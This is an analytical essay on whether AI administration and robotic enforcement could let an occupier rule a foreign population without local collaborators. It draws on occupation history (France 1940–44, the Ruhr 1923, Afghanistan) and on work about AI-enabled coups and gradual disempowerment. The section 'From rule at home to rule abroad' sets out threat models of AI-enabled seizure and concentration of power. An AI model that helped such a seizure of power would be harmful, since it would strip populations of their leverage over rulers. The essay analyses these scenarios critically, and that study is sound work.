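# Ruling conquered territory with AI administration and robots instead of local collaborators and garrisons

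## Why occupiers have needed local helpers and troops, and how AI might replace them

Occupation is the control of a territory and its people by a foreign power, whether or not that power claims the land as its own. For a strong modern army, winning control is often easier than governing afterwards. The invasions of Afghanistan in 2001 and Iraq in 2003 were over quickly and, as the political scientist Erik Gartzke (2019) notes in *Blood and robots*, met little effective resistance. Running the two countries then took years and required large numbers of soldiers, police, clerks, interpreters and engineers.

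An occupier brings some of the people it needs from home and finds many of the others locally. Its own troops and police stationed in the territory are its garrison. A collaborator is a local person who does the occupier's work, willingly or under pressure, whether as a mayor, a police chief or a clerk who keeps the land register.

Some writers now argue that AI and robots could take over from garrison and collaborators alike. If they are right, a state with a large enough lead could rule foreign populations that refuse to help it. How plausible that sounds depends a good deal on which part of ruling one has in mind, so it helps to split the job into five tasks:

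- Finding out what people do. An official who wants to know who moved into a flat last month asks the caretaker.
- Administering. Somebody has to register a birth, or pay a pension to the right widow on the right day.
- Enforcing. A patrol stops a van after curfew and arrests the driver if it has to.
- Keeping services and production going. A technician restarts the pump when the water pressure drops.
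- Being obeyed without force. A driver stops at a red light on an empty street with nobody watching.

An occupier's other jobs take fewer people when the population obeys without being forced. A few officers can deal with the exceptions if nearly everyone pays taxes, registers and stays in after curfew, but there are soon too few officers if most people refuse.

### Why rulers have depended on the ruled

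The historian Ronald Robinson gave the classic account of this dependence in overseas empires in a 1972 essay subtitled *Sketch for a Theory of Collaboration*. He asked how "a handful of European pro-consuls" could have steered societies as large and varied as those of Asia and Africa, and answered that local people did much of the work for them. *Cooperation and Empire*, by Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, explains that Robinson thought local collaboration helped to create empires, then to preserve them, and eventually to dissolve them. The book adds that "collaboration" may have been a neutral word for him, but that French and German readers cannot hear it without thinking of the Nazi occupation.

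British India is the usual example. Around 1900, about a thousand members of the Indian Civil Service, nearly all of them British, headed the administration of close to 300 million people, or one senior official for every 300,000. The accountants, constables and court clerks under them were overwhelmingly Indian. The army had roughly 75,000 British soldiers, or one for every 4,000 inhabitants, and about twice as many Indian soldiers.

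People had mixed reasons for serving. Bührer and colleagues describe Ghulam Husain Khan, whose family had served the Mughal and Bengal governments. He offered his services to the British in the 1770s, but also described how the East India Company's misgovernment was draining Bengal of its wealth. When cooperation failed, colonial states usually tried to enforce it with violence. Bührer and colleagues also observe that in the late nineteenth century colonial states replaced chiefs and other traditional go-betweens with bureaucracies, lost touch with their subjects as a result, and so helped to bring on decolonisation. An occupier that replaced its mayors with software would be making a similar change, though it would have much better means of watching people than a district office had.

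Gene Sharp, an American theorist of nonviolent resistance, turned the point about empires into a general theory of power. In the excerpts from his work published as *Social Power* (2016), he argues that a ruler has no more strength in body and mind than anyone else, so the power to rule must come from outside the ruler. Its sources are money, manpower, skills, administration, police, courts and the belief that the ruler has a right to command. In his view, all of these depend on the cooperation of the population and of the ruler's paid helpers, so under some circumstances those people can reduce or cut off the supply.

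According to *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, an essay by the social scientist Brian Martin, Sharp held that people obey rulers out of fear of punishment, habit, self-interest, a sense of moral obligation, identification with the ruler, indifference and lack of self-confidence. A foreign occupier starts with little moral authority and few people who identify with it, so it relies on fear, habit and self-interest.

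Sharp's theory assumes that a ruler's power depends on people, which nobody had much reason to question when he wrote. Subjects have a hold over the ruler only because of this dependence. *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* lists among the sources of power the number of people who obey and assist the ruler, and their skills and knowledge. If machines did the work of clerks and policemen, a strike by those workers would deprive the ruler of much less.

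The political philosopher Hannah Arendt partly anticipated this possibility in *On Violence* (1969). She distinguishes power from violence, which most theorists conflate. Power is the ability of people to act in concert, and it lasts as long as the group holds together. Violence relies on implements, and up to a point it can do without large numbers of people. No government has ever rested on violence alone, because even a tyrant needs helpers, and a totalitarian ruler needs a secret police and its informers. Arendt wrote that "only the development of robot soldiers" could change that, by letting one man with a push button destroy whomever he pleased.

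Arendt (1969) argues in *Reflections on Violence* that violence and power meet in nearly pure form in a foreign invasion. The invader will at once try to set up a "Quisling" government (after the Norwegian who headed one under the Germans) because it needs a native base. In her view, ruling without such a base is very hard but possible. She thought Gandhi's nonviolent campaign would have ended in massacre and submission had he faced Stalin or Hitler instead of the British. She held that a gun can produce instant obedience but never power, and that a victor who relies on it loses some of his own power.

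Arendt's robots would let their owner destroy people at the push of a button, but they would not pay pensions, restart pumps or identify whom to destroy, which was the informers' job. Of the five tasks, they cover only enforcing. The argument here is wider because it also covers machines that do office work and run control rooms.

### How many soldiers and police it takes

Military planners measure a garrison by its force ratio, the number of soldiers and police per thousand inhabitants. *Force Requirements in Stability Operations* (James Quinlivan, 1995), the standard article on the subject, explains why they count inhabitants rather than insurgents (armed groups that fight an occupier or government from among the population). Chasing insurgents takes relatively few troops, but guarding towns, checking movements and cutting insurgents off from local support takes many, and that work grows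 with the population.

Quinlivan compared a range of past operations, including several in which a government was policing its own territory:

| Place | Soldiers and police | Per thousand inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| American Zone of Germany, from late 1945 | one constable per 450 civilians | 2.2 |
| Cambodia, UN mission | about 20,000 | 2.2 |
| Punjab, India, early 1990s | about 115,000 | 5.7 |
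| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 24,000 | 6.6 |
| Malaya, 1952 | more than 111,000 | about 20 |
| Northern Ireland, for over 25 years | about 32,000 | about 20 |

Ordinary policing in the United States at the time took 2.3 officers per thousand residents, slightly more than the force that policed defeated Germany. That force had modest aims, such as public order and control of the black market, and the population had stopped fighting, while Malaya and Northern Ireland had active insurgencies. Much of the difference between 2 and 20 per thousand seems to be the extra force needed when people do not obey, although six cases are too few to settle that.

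The Malayan figure also includes many local collaborators, as nearly all historical force ratios do. Only about 40,000 of the 111,000 were regular troops, and those included the Malay Regiment. The other 71,000 were the colony's own police and special constables. The ratio leaves out a Home Guard of 210,000, not all of whom were armed or active. To fill every post from home, Britain would have needed two or three times as many soldiers as it had there.

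From cases like these, about 20 per thousand became the commonly quoted ratio, which means 20,000 people on duty in a city of one million. Soldiers also need time at home to rest and retrain. On Quinlivan's arithmetic for six-month tours, an army can keep a third of its soldiers in the field if they get a year between deployments, and a fifth if they get two years. Holding the city would therefore tie up 60,000 troops with one-year breaks, or 100,000 with two-year breaks. Quinlivan's own example uses 10 per thousand. Even at that ratio, one city of a million could absorb about a quarter of the US Army's regular infantry battalions, and every infantry soldier in the army would have served a tour there within two years. He concluded that many countries are too big for outsiders to stabilise.

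Quinlivan called the cases behind his figure of 20 per thousand suggestive, and warned that having enough troops is necessary for success but not sufficient. The foreword to John McGrath's *Troop Density*, a US Army history of seven operations, says that the figure rests on some questionable assumptions. In 2011 the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman tested it against data on 171 counterinsurgency campaigns since the First World War, and found no support for 20 per thousand as a threshold that separates success from failure. The 20,000 for a city of one million is therefore best read as a rough indication of scale, since an occupier might succeed with 15,000 and can easily lose with 25,000. Still, occupations that met resistance have required tens of thousands of people, which is reason enough to ask whether robots could replace them.

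### The case that machines could revive occupation

Gartzke's article is mostly about battle and discusses occupation only in its conclusion. He writes that suppressing populations takes a lot of labour, and that the major weapons of the last century did little to change that: "Heavy bombers and submarines are pretty poor at crowd control." The high labour cost of occupation appears to have helped end European colonialism. Powerful states found it cheaper to leave governing to local dictators. Cheap automated ground systems could reverse this by patrolling and doing other routine occupation work for much less than reliable human occupiers cost. Gartzke mentions the remotely controlled systems that Israel had already put on its borders, and suggests that states might one day "dial in" an occupation from afar. He hedges these claims with "may" throughout, and expects the effect mainly where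 holding the ground brings some further benefit, such as resources to plunder or a position to deny to a rival.

Behind this stands a model that Gartzke published in 2011 with the economist Dominic Rohner, in *The Political Economy of Imperialism, Decolonization and Development*. A state that wants something has three ways to get it, which Gartzke, in the slides *Democracy and Robots*, labels "make", "buy" and "take". It takes when taking is cheap. A rough rendering of the comparison between taking and buying (a simplification, not the authors' own equation) is that a state will prefer to take when

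*w × L + K < P*

where *L* is the number of people needed to seize and hold the place, *w* is what each of them costs, *K* is the cost of equipment and *P* is what the same goods would cost in trade.

Gartzke and Rohner use this kind of reasoning to explain why empires grew and then ended. A country with a lead in military technology can conquer cheaply, so it expands. Later the lead erodes, and as the imperial economy gets richer, wages (*w*) rise, while land, minerals and captured machinery matter less to it. Colonies then cost more to hold and are worth less, so the empire gives them up. Military automation would lower *L*, because a country with high wages and plenty of capital could put robots at the checkpoints instead of paying people high wages to hold foreign ground. Gartzke therefore speaks of a possible "second colonial era".

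This has a limit, according to the same slides, because rulers cannot easily coerce knowledge work and have to reward it instead. Cheap robots would make an oilfield or a strait more tempting than a city of programmers, and Gartzke expects targets to be chosen less for "stuff" than for strategy. German rule in Western Europe offers the best evidence on whether conquest has been profitable in the past.

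A more basic doubt is whether collaborators can be treated simply as labour. The make-buy-take model treats local policemen and imported soldiers as labour at different prices, and robots as cheaper labour still. In Robinson's account, collaborators brought knowledge of the place and standing among its people, which an occupier could not pay to bring in from the capital. AI may be able to replace the knowledge, but it is much less obvious what would replace the standing.

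Gartzke's article also distinguishes conquest from coercion. A mugger who says "give me all of your money" is coercing his victim, who still decides whether to hand it over. A mugger who knocks the victim out and goes through his pockets has conquered him. Occupiers have always conquered land and then had to coerce or persuade the people who made it useful. If an engineer refuses to run a plant, the occupier can punish him but cannot take his skill by force. If the argument is right, AI would let occupiers do more of the work of ruling without the cooperation of the people they rule.

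### From rule at home to rule abroad

Gartzke mostly discusses robots working on the street. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, makes the fullest case that everybody else could be replaced too. It starts from a premise close to Sharp's, that even dictators rely on others, since force needs soldiers, government needs civil servants and the economy needs workers. AI that surpasses top human experts, together with robots that can do physical work, would remove each of these dependencies. Robots could replace soldiers and obey one person. AI systems could replace officials and make surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents easier. Strikes and civil disobedience might fail because AI workers could replace anyone who stopped working.

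Benjamin Todd estimates that a humanoid robot costs about 18 dollars an hour to run, and that this would fall below one dollar once factories make them in large numbers. In the city of one million, running 20,000 robots day and night would cost about 3.2 billion dollars a year at 18 dollars an hour and about 175 million at one dollar. These totals don't include robots lost to gunfire, and they assume that a robot could do a constable's work. Forethought says that matching humans at all tasks needs significant technical progress.

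*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower route to a similar outcome, without a coup. States look after their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. As AI takes over that work, states need their citizens less and have less reason to listen to them. Gartzke had made the related point that paying workers and giving them the vote are "two sides of the same coin".

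Both works are mainly about rule at home, and their argument becomes stronger in some ways and weaker in others when applied to foreign rule. A president who wants to turn the army on his own citizens has to worry that soldiers will refuse, and loyal robots solve that problem. An occupier worries less about refusal because its soldiers are foreigners to the people they police. Its problem is that soldiers are too few and too expensive. An occupier also has an economy elsewhere, so it can survive a collapse of production in the territory, whereas a domestic ruler could not survive one at home.

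In other ways, foreign rule is harder than rule after a domestic coup. The leader of a coup speaks the language and inherits a working state, with its registers, courts, tax rolls and habits of compliance. An occupier may find the registers burnt and the officials gone. The population regards it as alien and may have armed allies across the border. Other governments can refuse to recognise what it has done, cut off its trade or arm its enemies. Anyone extending an argument about domestic coups to foreign rule therefore also has to explain how the occupier gets the information it did not inherit, and why the rest of the world lets it carry on.

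Some writers answer that last point by saying the AI lead itself would settle it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. Forethought thinks that very rapid AI development might give one country extreme dominance over all others, so that whoever staged a coup there could in effect take control of the rest of the world. Forethought mentions this in one sentence of its report, as a reason to worry about coups, and does not describe how each district would then be governed. An overwhelming lead in weapons would deal with foreign armies and perhaps with foreign sanctions, but the occupier would still need people or machines to do administrative work such as paying pensions.

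### The argument in steps

These pieces combine into the following argument for occupation by machine. Each premise that the historical and present-day cases can test is listed with the relevant cases.

1. Ruling a foreign population means getting the five tasks done, and until now each has taken many people.
2. Occupiers cannot bring enough people from home at a price they will go on paying, so they depend on collaborators.
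3. That dependence gives the population a hold over the occupier, because officials, police and workers can refuse. Western Europe under German rule and the Ruhr in 1923 show how strong the hold was.
4. Sensors and AI can find out what an occupier needs to know without local informers. Drone strikes in Pakistan's tribal areas and the barrier around Gaza bear on this.
5. AI administration, meaning records, payments, permits and case decisions handled by AI systems instead of officials, can work without cooperative clerks and citizens. Australia, the Netherlands and Michigan have automated welfare decisions, under much friendlier conditions.
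6. Robotic enforcement, meaning patrol, guarding, arrest and armed force by remotely controlled or autonomous machines, can replace most of a garrison at lower cost, and insurgents cannot cheaply adapt to it. Iraq and the ground robots in Ukraine are the evidence here.
7. With few of its own soldiers at risk, an occupier can stay as long as it likes. Afghanistan is the test of whether casualties were what made it leave.
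8. Machines and imported specialists can keep services and production going, at least for whatever the occupier came to get. The Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant and the oilfields of the Niger Delta show how this goes when locals are unwilling.
9. Enough people will comply without force that the machines do not have to compel every act. Russian rule in occupied Ukraine is the closest current case.
10. Other states will be unable or unwilling to make the occupation cost more than it is worth. Kuwait, Crimea and the annexations of 2022 (an annexation being a state's declaration that occupied land is now part of its own territory) bear on this.

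Conclusion: a sufficiently dominant power could rule foreign populations without their cooperation.

The premises about machines are new, and the sixth has already drawn criticism. *Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay on unmanned war, cites a warning by the American general Matthew Ridgway in the 1950s against fighting the "cheap and easy way" with aircraft and ships. The essay warns that relying on machines can let conditions on the ground deteriorate until only large numbers of foot soldiers can restore control. The analogy may not hold, because the robots Gartzke has in mind, unlike aircraft and ships, could stand on a street corner.

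How much of the list an occupier needs also depends on what it wants. An occupier that wants a province to pay taxes and stay quiet for thirty years needs nearly all of it, while one that wants only a naval base and a strip of empty coast doesn't need to run a pension office. A power prepared to expel or kill the inhabitants needs very little of the list, since, as Gartzke notes, a conqueror can take land without its people. But the claim at issue is about ruling people who are still there.

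## Western Europe under German rule and the Ruhr in 1923: an economy with and without cooperation

In the spring of 1940 Germany conquered Denmark, Norway, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg and France in under three months. Within weeks most of these countries' officials, policemen and factory workers were back at work under German orders. When French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's coal and steel district, in 1923, the officials, railwaymen and mine managers there refused to work for them. Both occupied societies were industrial and had little means of fighting back, so comparing them is about as close as history comes to a test of how much an occupier gains from local cooperation.

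### Governing through other people's ministries

The Germans called their system *Aufsichtsverwaltung*, or supervisory administration. They gave the orders and checked the results, while the existing ministries, prefectures and town halls drafted the rules, kept the files and did the work. In Paris, the military administration had a department for administration under Werner Best and one for the economy under Elmar Michel, according to INHA, France's national institute of art history. Each monitored the French ministries in its field.

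In 1941 Best, a lawyer and SS officer, compared the German administrations across Europe and was pleased with how few Germans some of them used. Denmark, which kept its king, parliament and government, had about 90 German officials for 3.8 million people. The Netherlands, under a Nazi civilian governor, had about 1,600 for 9 million. The military administration in France had between 1,000 and 2,000, not counting the soldiers and clerks in its local commands.

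In 1942 Germany had about 3,000 policemen in the occupied part of France, or one for every 8,000 inhabitants, while the French police and gendarmerie had nearly 100,000 men across the whole country. Very few members of the Gestapo went to France, according to Chemins de mémoire's *German police and agents in Occupied France*, and the German army's own administration and field police mainly carried out the repression. Germany also kept hundreds of thousands of soldiers in France. Most were there to fight the British, but everyone knew they could be used against the population.

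The arrest of foreign Jews in Paris in July 1942 shows how a German demand passed through French offices.

1. In September 1940 a German ordinance ordered Jews in the occupied zone to register. In Paris they did so at French police stations, and clerks at the prefecture of police sorted about 150,000 names into a card index by surname, street, nationality and trade.
2. In early July 1942 René Bousquet, the head of the French national police, agreed with the SS that French policemen would arrest Jews who were foreign or stateless.
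3. The clerks pulled about 27,000 cards for the nationalities concerned and divided them up by district. Written instructions told the officers to check identities, ignore arguments, turn off the gas and leave any pets with the concierge.
4. On 16 and 17 July about 4,500 French policemen went from door to door and arrested some 13,000 people, more than 4,000 of them children. City buses took most of the families to an indoor cycling stadium, the Vélodrome d'Hiver.
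5. French gendarmes guarded the transit camps, and French railwaymen drove the trains to the German border. Nearly all the prisoners died at Auschwitz.

A handful of SS officers set the target and negotiated, and French people did almost all the filing and arresting. Even so, about half of the people listed on the cards escaped, many because someone, sometimes a policeman, had warned them. A database and a robot patrol would not have warned anybody. Of everything the Germans asked the French state to do, arresting named people at known addresses is probably what machines could most easily take over. But the names and addresses existed only because people had registered, which most did because they were used to obeying French officials.

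In September 1944 the Germans, who no longer trusted the Danish police, disbanded the force and deported about 2,000 of its men. Germany had no one to send in their place, so Denmark relied on makeshift watchmen for the last eight months of the war, and robbery rose steeply.

### What Germany took from France

The armistice of June 1940 made France pay for the German army of occupation. Germany set the bill at 20 million marks a day and the exchange rate at 20 francs to the mark, which overvalued the mark by around half. France therefore owed 400 million francs a day, or about 146 billion a year, far more than the troops cost. The French government borrowed most of this from the Bank of France, which in effect created the money, and paid it into a German account. German agencies used the account to buy wheat, lorries, aircraft engines and concrete for coastal defences.

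Germany also extracted wealth from France through trade. The French treasury paid French firms in francs for their exports to Germany, while Germany recorded its debt to France in Berlin and did not pay it. Occhino, Oosterlinck and White (2008), in *How Much Can a Victor Force the Vanquished to Pay?*, count the occupation charges among the largest international transfers on record. An earlier draft of the paper opens with a remark by a French writer, Arnoult, that the Germans took nothing by force and bought everything correctly, with money they had stolen from the French.

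The payments came to more than a third of French national income in 1941 and 1942, and to about half in 1943. Occhino and colleagues estimate that the burden was at least as heavy as a 16 percent cut in French consumption lasting twenty years. On top of that burden, French workers were drafted to Germany and real wages fell.

German buyers also relied on French organisations to get factories to accept their orders. In 1940 the Vichy government, which ran France under the armistice, set up committees for each industry to share out scarce coal and metal. A car maker could get steel and keep its workers by taking German orders, and could expect to close if it refused. By 1943 most of the output of the French vehicle and aircraft industries went to Germany. That September the French production minister, Jean Bichelonne, agreed with Albert Speer, who ran German armaments, that workers in French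 factories producing for Germany would be exempt from the draft that sent French workers to Germany.

French leaders handed over more money and manpower than the armistice required, and not only out of fear. They expected Britain to surrender soon and wanted a good place in a German Europe, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*. Occhino and colleagues, quoted in The Wilson Quarterly, conclude that the resulting level of extraction was probably the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact." The French state taxed, borrowed, rationed bread, held down wages and kept the franc acceptable in shops. Without it, an occupier would first have had to build the means to do all this.

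Germany's exploitation of France still partly failed. French output fell well below its pre-war level, so Germany was taking a growing share of a shrinking total. Farmers and manufacturers hid part of their output and sold it on the black market. The labour draft sent more than 600,000 people to Germany, but it also drove tens of thousands of young men into hiding, some of whom joined the armed resistance. France was easy to exploit while Germany wanted goods produced there, but this became harder once Germany wanted French workers sent to Germany.

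### The Ruhr stops work

The occupation of the Ruhr began as an attempt at the same kind of supervision. After the First World War, Germany owed the victors reparations, partly in coal. When it fell behind, five French divisions and a small number of Belgian troops marched into the Ruhr on 11 January 1923, according to German History in Documents and Images. The force later grew to between 70,000 and 100,000 soldiers for about four million people, or roughly 20 per thousand, the ratio that planners quoted decades later. A body of engineers and officials known as MICUM came with the troops to make sure that German mines and factories kept up the deliveries. France also had larger hopes, and its prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, expected that "by March or April Germany will fall to pieces", according to 1914-1918-online's *Ruhr Occupation* (2016).

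MICUM had few people to supervise because the German government told officials, railwaymen and companies to refuse all orders from the occupiers, and paid the wages of those who stopped work. This passive resistance was mostly peaceful, though a few right-wing paramilitaries carried out sabotage. On 20 January French soldiers arrested five leading mine owners who would not deliver coal. Two days later 75,000 miners and steelworkers went on strike in response, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, and railwaymen took up rails and blocked the lines with idle wagons and timber.

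The table compares the Ruhr's coal output with the coal and coke that reached France, Belgium and Luxembourg through the occupation, counting coke as its equivalent in coal. The output figures come from the Institute of Economics' *The Ruhr-Lorraine Industrial Problem*, a 1925 book by Guy Greer, who had worked on coal for the Allied Reparation Commission. The delivery figures come from a British government estimate given to parliament and printed in Hansard, the official record of debates.

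| Month | Ruhr coal output (thousand tons) | Reaching the three countries (thousand tons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1922, monthly average | 8,046 | 1,297 |
| January 1923 | 7,722 | 6 |
| February | 6,359 | 73 |
| March | 5,874 | 74 |
| April | 3,819 | 286 |
| May | 2,642 | 522 |
| June | 2,099 | 706 |
| July | 1,766 | 571 |
| August | 1,564 | 530 |
| September | 1,727 | 547 |
| October | 2,299 | 561 |
| November | 1,956 | 843 |
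| December | 4,294 | 1,056 |
| January 1924 | 6,490 | 1,264 |
| February | 7,582 | 1,399 |
| March | 8,032 | 1,810 |

(The 1922 figure is for ordinary reparation deliveries. Another 618,000 tons of those arrived in January 1923, and small amounts until May. The July figure adds up the three countries' shares, which come to less than the total printed in Hansard.)

In February the occupiers obtained about a twentieth of the coal Germany had delivered the year before. By June they obtained about half, even though the mines were producing only a quarter of their normal output. They were carting away coal that German miners had dug earlier and left in heaps at the pits. According to the Institute of Economics, they could do practically nothing else and never seriously considered running the mines with soldiers or forced labour, because the industry was too big and they had almost nobody who could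 direct the technical work.

A garrison this dense could guard a coal heap or arrest a mine owner with little trouble. More soldiers would not have helped with the mining, because the occupiers were short of miners, engineers and managers.

### What the imported railwaymen could do

The occupiers did try to replace the local workforce on the railways. At the end of January they had 3,500 French railwaymen on a network with 700 stations that needed 70,000 skilled men, according to a press cable in the Evening Post's *French Staff Too Small* (1923). Many trains, including military ones, had derailed. On the left bank of the Rhine, where a rail strike was spreading, the French commander, General Degoutte, put his men into a few key stations. Another cable in the Evening Post reported that he hoped junior German staff would work alongside them so that he wouldn't have to bring in more men.

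Few did. In March, France and Belgium set up their own railway authority, the Régie, for the occupied territory and eventually brought in more than ten thousand railwaymen from home. These men had to learn unfamiliar signals and junctions, on lines that the departing staff had sometimes sabotaged. German passengers and firms boycotted the trains where they could. The Régie still ran a reduced service, with priority for troops and for coal to the west. In August the Paris newspaper *Le Matin* reported that 7,000 German railwaymen remained in the territory, down from 70,000 in March, and that receipts were 97 percent of expenses, according to the Waikato Times' *French Rule in Ruhr* (1923). *Le Matin* supported the occupation, and the cable does not specify what it counted as an expense.

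The occupiers expelled about 140,000 people from the Ruhr and the Rhineland, mostly officials and railwaymen with their families. Expelling a stationmaster stopped him from obstructing the trains, but it also meant the occupiers could not force him to run them, so each expulsion made them more dependent on their own staff. An occupier with machines to do the work would not face that trade-off, so it would have less reason to avoid expelling people.

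Gustav Stresemann, chancellor since August, called off the resistance on 26 September because the German government could not afford to continue it. The government was paying idle workers while losing the Ruhr's taxes and coal, and it printed money to cover the gap. The mark fell from about 18,000 to the dollar in January to around 100 million in September. The occupiers had sealed the district off from the rest of Germany, food was short, and according to 1914-1918-online, 300,000 starving children went to stay with farming families elsewhere. Food riots broke out, and there were signs that some people were ready to work with the French.

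Coal deliveries did not fully resume until November, when the mine owners signed agreements with MICUM promising to deliver part of their output without payment. German miners and managers then returned to the pits. By February 1924 the three countries were getting more coal than they had in 1922. Eight months of pressure eventually produced coal by forcing the local workforce back to work, while the imported workforce had mainly moved coal that was already there.

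How much this tells us about machines depends on why the imported workforce fell short. One reason was that France couldn't spare 70,000 railwaymen, let alone several hundred thousand miners. Cheap, mass-produced robots would remove that limit. The other reason was that the imported workers didn't know the particular pits and lines, and some of that knowledge was held by people who had left or refused to talk. AI might recover a good part of it from plans, sensors and trial runs, but trial and error in a coal mine can kill people and flood galleries. The Ruhr shows that a small imported workforce can serve an occupier's most urgent needs while the rest of the economy stands still. We can't tell from it what a full-size workforce would have achieved, because France never sent one.

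Something similar happened in the Netherlands in September 1944, when the Dutch government in exile called a rail strike and about 30,000 railwaymen walked out. Germany brought in several thousand of its own railway workers and kept its military trains running. It did not use the trains to feed the Dutch, and for some weeks it banned food shipments by water. About 20,000 people died in the famine that followed. A modest number of imported workers was enough to run the trains Germany cared about, and the Dutch population suffered most. The strikers had assumed, in line with Sharp's theory of power, that an occupier would be in trouble without local workers.

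### Whether the Ruhr paid

French ministers said the Ruhr occupation made a profit. According to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Ruhr Occupation* (1923), Poincaré told parliamentary committees in May that it had cost 63.65 million francs up to the beginning of the month. Customs, licences, forests and fines had brought in 36 million, and the seized coal and coke were worth another 36.68 million, leaving a surplus of about 9 million. But in March the finance ministry had estimated that the occupation would need 196 million for the same four months, including 36 million that the troops would have cost at home. If the government spent the other 160 million, the occupation lost nearly 90 million.

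Neither sum includes the coal that Germany would have delivered anyway. Greer compared the 7.6 million tons that the Allies received in 1923 with 18.1 million in 1922, and judged that as a source of coal the occupation was "worse than useless". France also had to find fuel elsewhere, and its imports of British coal rose from 13.6 million tons in 1922 to 18.8 million in 1923 (Hansard, 1925). Coke, which French steelworks needed most, was harder to replace. French coke imports from Germany fell by 2.2 million tons, and extra British coke made up only about a tenth of that.

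The occupation's accounts look better if they include 1924, because it seems to have lost money in its first eight months and made some in the following year. An estimate in Hansard, based on French and Belgian figures, put Allied receipts from January to August 1924 at about 1.9 million tons a month, a quarter more than in 1922. Later historians have put the net receipts of the whole occupation at nearly 900 million gold marks, less than one percent of the 132 billion that Germany nominally owed. That figure doesn't count the steel that France failed to make, or the political consequences. As the French government's finances worsened, it turned to Britain and the United States for help and had to accept a settlement under which it left the Ruhr.

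### Liberman and Brooks on whether conquest pays

In *Does Conquest Pay?*, the political scientist Liberman (1996) uses both occupations to argue against the common belief that modern nations are too nationalistic to exploit. He also examines Belgium in the First World War, Japan's empire and Soviet control of Eastern Europe, and concludes that ruthless invaders can make industrial societies work for them. France under German rule is his strongest case. He counts the early months in the Ruhr as a failure for the occupiers and blames their lack of ruthlessness, since the French were harsh but did not starve or shoot people on anything like the Nazi scale.

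Liberman argues that modernization makes a society easier to coerce as well as richer. A peasant can live off his own field while he defies the occupier, but a city worker who loses his wages and ration card soon goes hungry. Good roads and telephones let a small force reach trouble quickly. Liberman also expected information technology to help the police more than the resistance, citing video cameras and computerised data banks in the mid-1990s. This supports part of the case for occupation by machine. If better surveillance makes threats more credible, AI could help an occupier extract more while local people go on doing the work.

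But his question is narrower than his title. He leaves out the cost of winning the war and of sanctions or attacks by other states, and he accepts that conquest usually loses money when those costs are included. *Vassals can be good for you* (1996), a review in Times Higher Education, called his answer firm but so heavily qualified as to be almost abstract.

Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, grants that Liberman had refuted the assumption that every modern population will resist, but objects first to Liberman's choice of cases. An occupier can only try to extract wealth from a country it has already subdued, and countries that are easy to subdue are likely to give little trouble afterwards. France fell in six weeks and then mostly complied. Britain might have behaved differently if Germany had conquered it. Brooks also doubts that the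 Soviet empire, the only case after 1945, was profitable at all. He cites a report that put Soviet subsidies to Eastern Europe at 17 billion dollars a year as late as 1988, which shocked the Soviet premier.

His larger argument would hold even if nobody resisted. In the most advanced economies, he says, much of the wealth is in what people know. An occupier can carry off a lathe but gets much less from it without the workers trained to use it. It can measure a miner's work by counting the tons, but it can't easily tell whether a software designer staring out of a window is thinking or shirking. It therefore has to supervise the designer more closely, which tends to reduce innovation. Investors also stay away from a territory whose ruler can confiscate whatever they build.

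Production has also spread across borders. A conqueror that seizes a gearbox factory may find that the engines are made in one foreign country and the body panels in another. It must then make the missing parts, buy them, or sell gearboxes to a company that is already looking for a safer supplier. Brooks thinks that none of these changes is decisive alone, but that together they have sharply reduced the gains from conquering the richest countries. He reasons from how firms behave in peacetime, because nobody has occupied such an economy since these changes.

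The two positions are largely compatible because they fit different kinds of economy. Liberman is convincing about economies like France's in 1940, which produced coal, wheat and lorries, and where a foreman could see whether people were making them. Brooks's doubts apply to places that produce new ideas or one part in a long supply chain. AI would help an occupier with some of the problems there, for instance by checking designers' work as they do it, but it would not bring back the foreign suppliers or the investors. It might also remove much of the motive for conquest, because an occupier whose AI could replace a conquered city's engineers could run the same AI at home. This is another reason an occupier would want an oilfield more than a city of programmers.

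## Afghanistan, 2001 to 2021: whether casualties made the occupier leave

France gave up the Ruhr mainly because of its finances, and few of its soldiers had died there. People more often attribute later withdrawals to soldiers' deaths. If deaths were the only reason occupiers left, one that used machines to patrol could stay indefinitely. The American war in Afghanistan is a good test of this explanation, because American deaths rose, fell and almost stopped over twenty years, and the United States still left.

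Afghanistan had its own government from December 2001, so this was an occupation only in a loose sense. But American and allied troops kept that government in power, and it fell before the last of them left.

### Deaths, troops and spending

Most of the death and troop figures below come from the *Afghanistan Index* by Gollob and O'Hanlon (2020). The spending figures come from the Department of Defense's *Section 1090 Report* (2024) and are for fiscal years, which begin the previous October.

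| Year | US military deaths | US troops (average) | Pentagon spending ($ billion) | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12 | 2,500 | 0.5 | Invasion |
| 2002 | 49 | 9,700 | 19.9 | |
| 2003 | 48 | 13,100 | 12.3 | |
| 2004 | 52 | 16,700 | 10.3 | |
| 2005 | 99 | 17,800 | 11.6 | |
| 2006 | 98 | 22,100 | 14.2 | |
| 2007 | 117 | 24,700 | 20.1 | |
| 2008 | 155 | 31,800 | 32.0 | |
| 2009 | 312 | 68,000 | 47.3 | December: Obama sends more troops and sets a date to start leaving |
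| 2010 | 499 | 90,000 | 77.0 | |
| 2011 | 418 | 90,000 | 96.6 | June: Obama orders the first withdrawals |
| 2012 | 310 | 68,000 | 97.5 | |
| 2013 | 128 | 60,000 | 77.7 | |
| 2014 | 55 | 29,000 | 59.5 | December: combat mission ends |
| 2015 | 22 | 6,900 | 46.7 | |
| 2016 | 14 | 7,000 | 37.8 | |
| 2017 | 11 | 14,000 | 40.6 | August: Trump sends more troops |
| 2018 | 14 | 14,000 | 36.0 | |
| 2019 | 24 | 8,500 | 38.5 | |
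| 2020 | 11 | falling towards 2,500 | 39.7 | February: Trump agrees with the Taliban to leave |
| 2021 | 13 | 2,500 in April | 34.1 | April: Biden orders full withdrawal |

Casualties may well have influenced the withdrawals that began in 2011. Barack Obama announced their start date at the end of a year in which deaths had doubled, though he also cited the killing of Osama bin Laden and the trillion dollars that a decade of war had cost.

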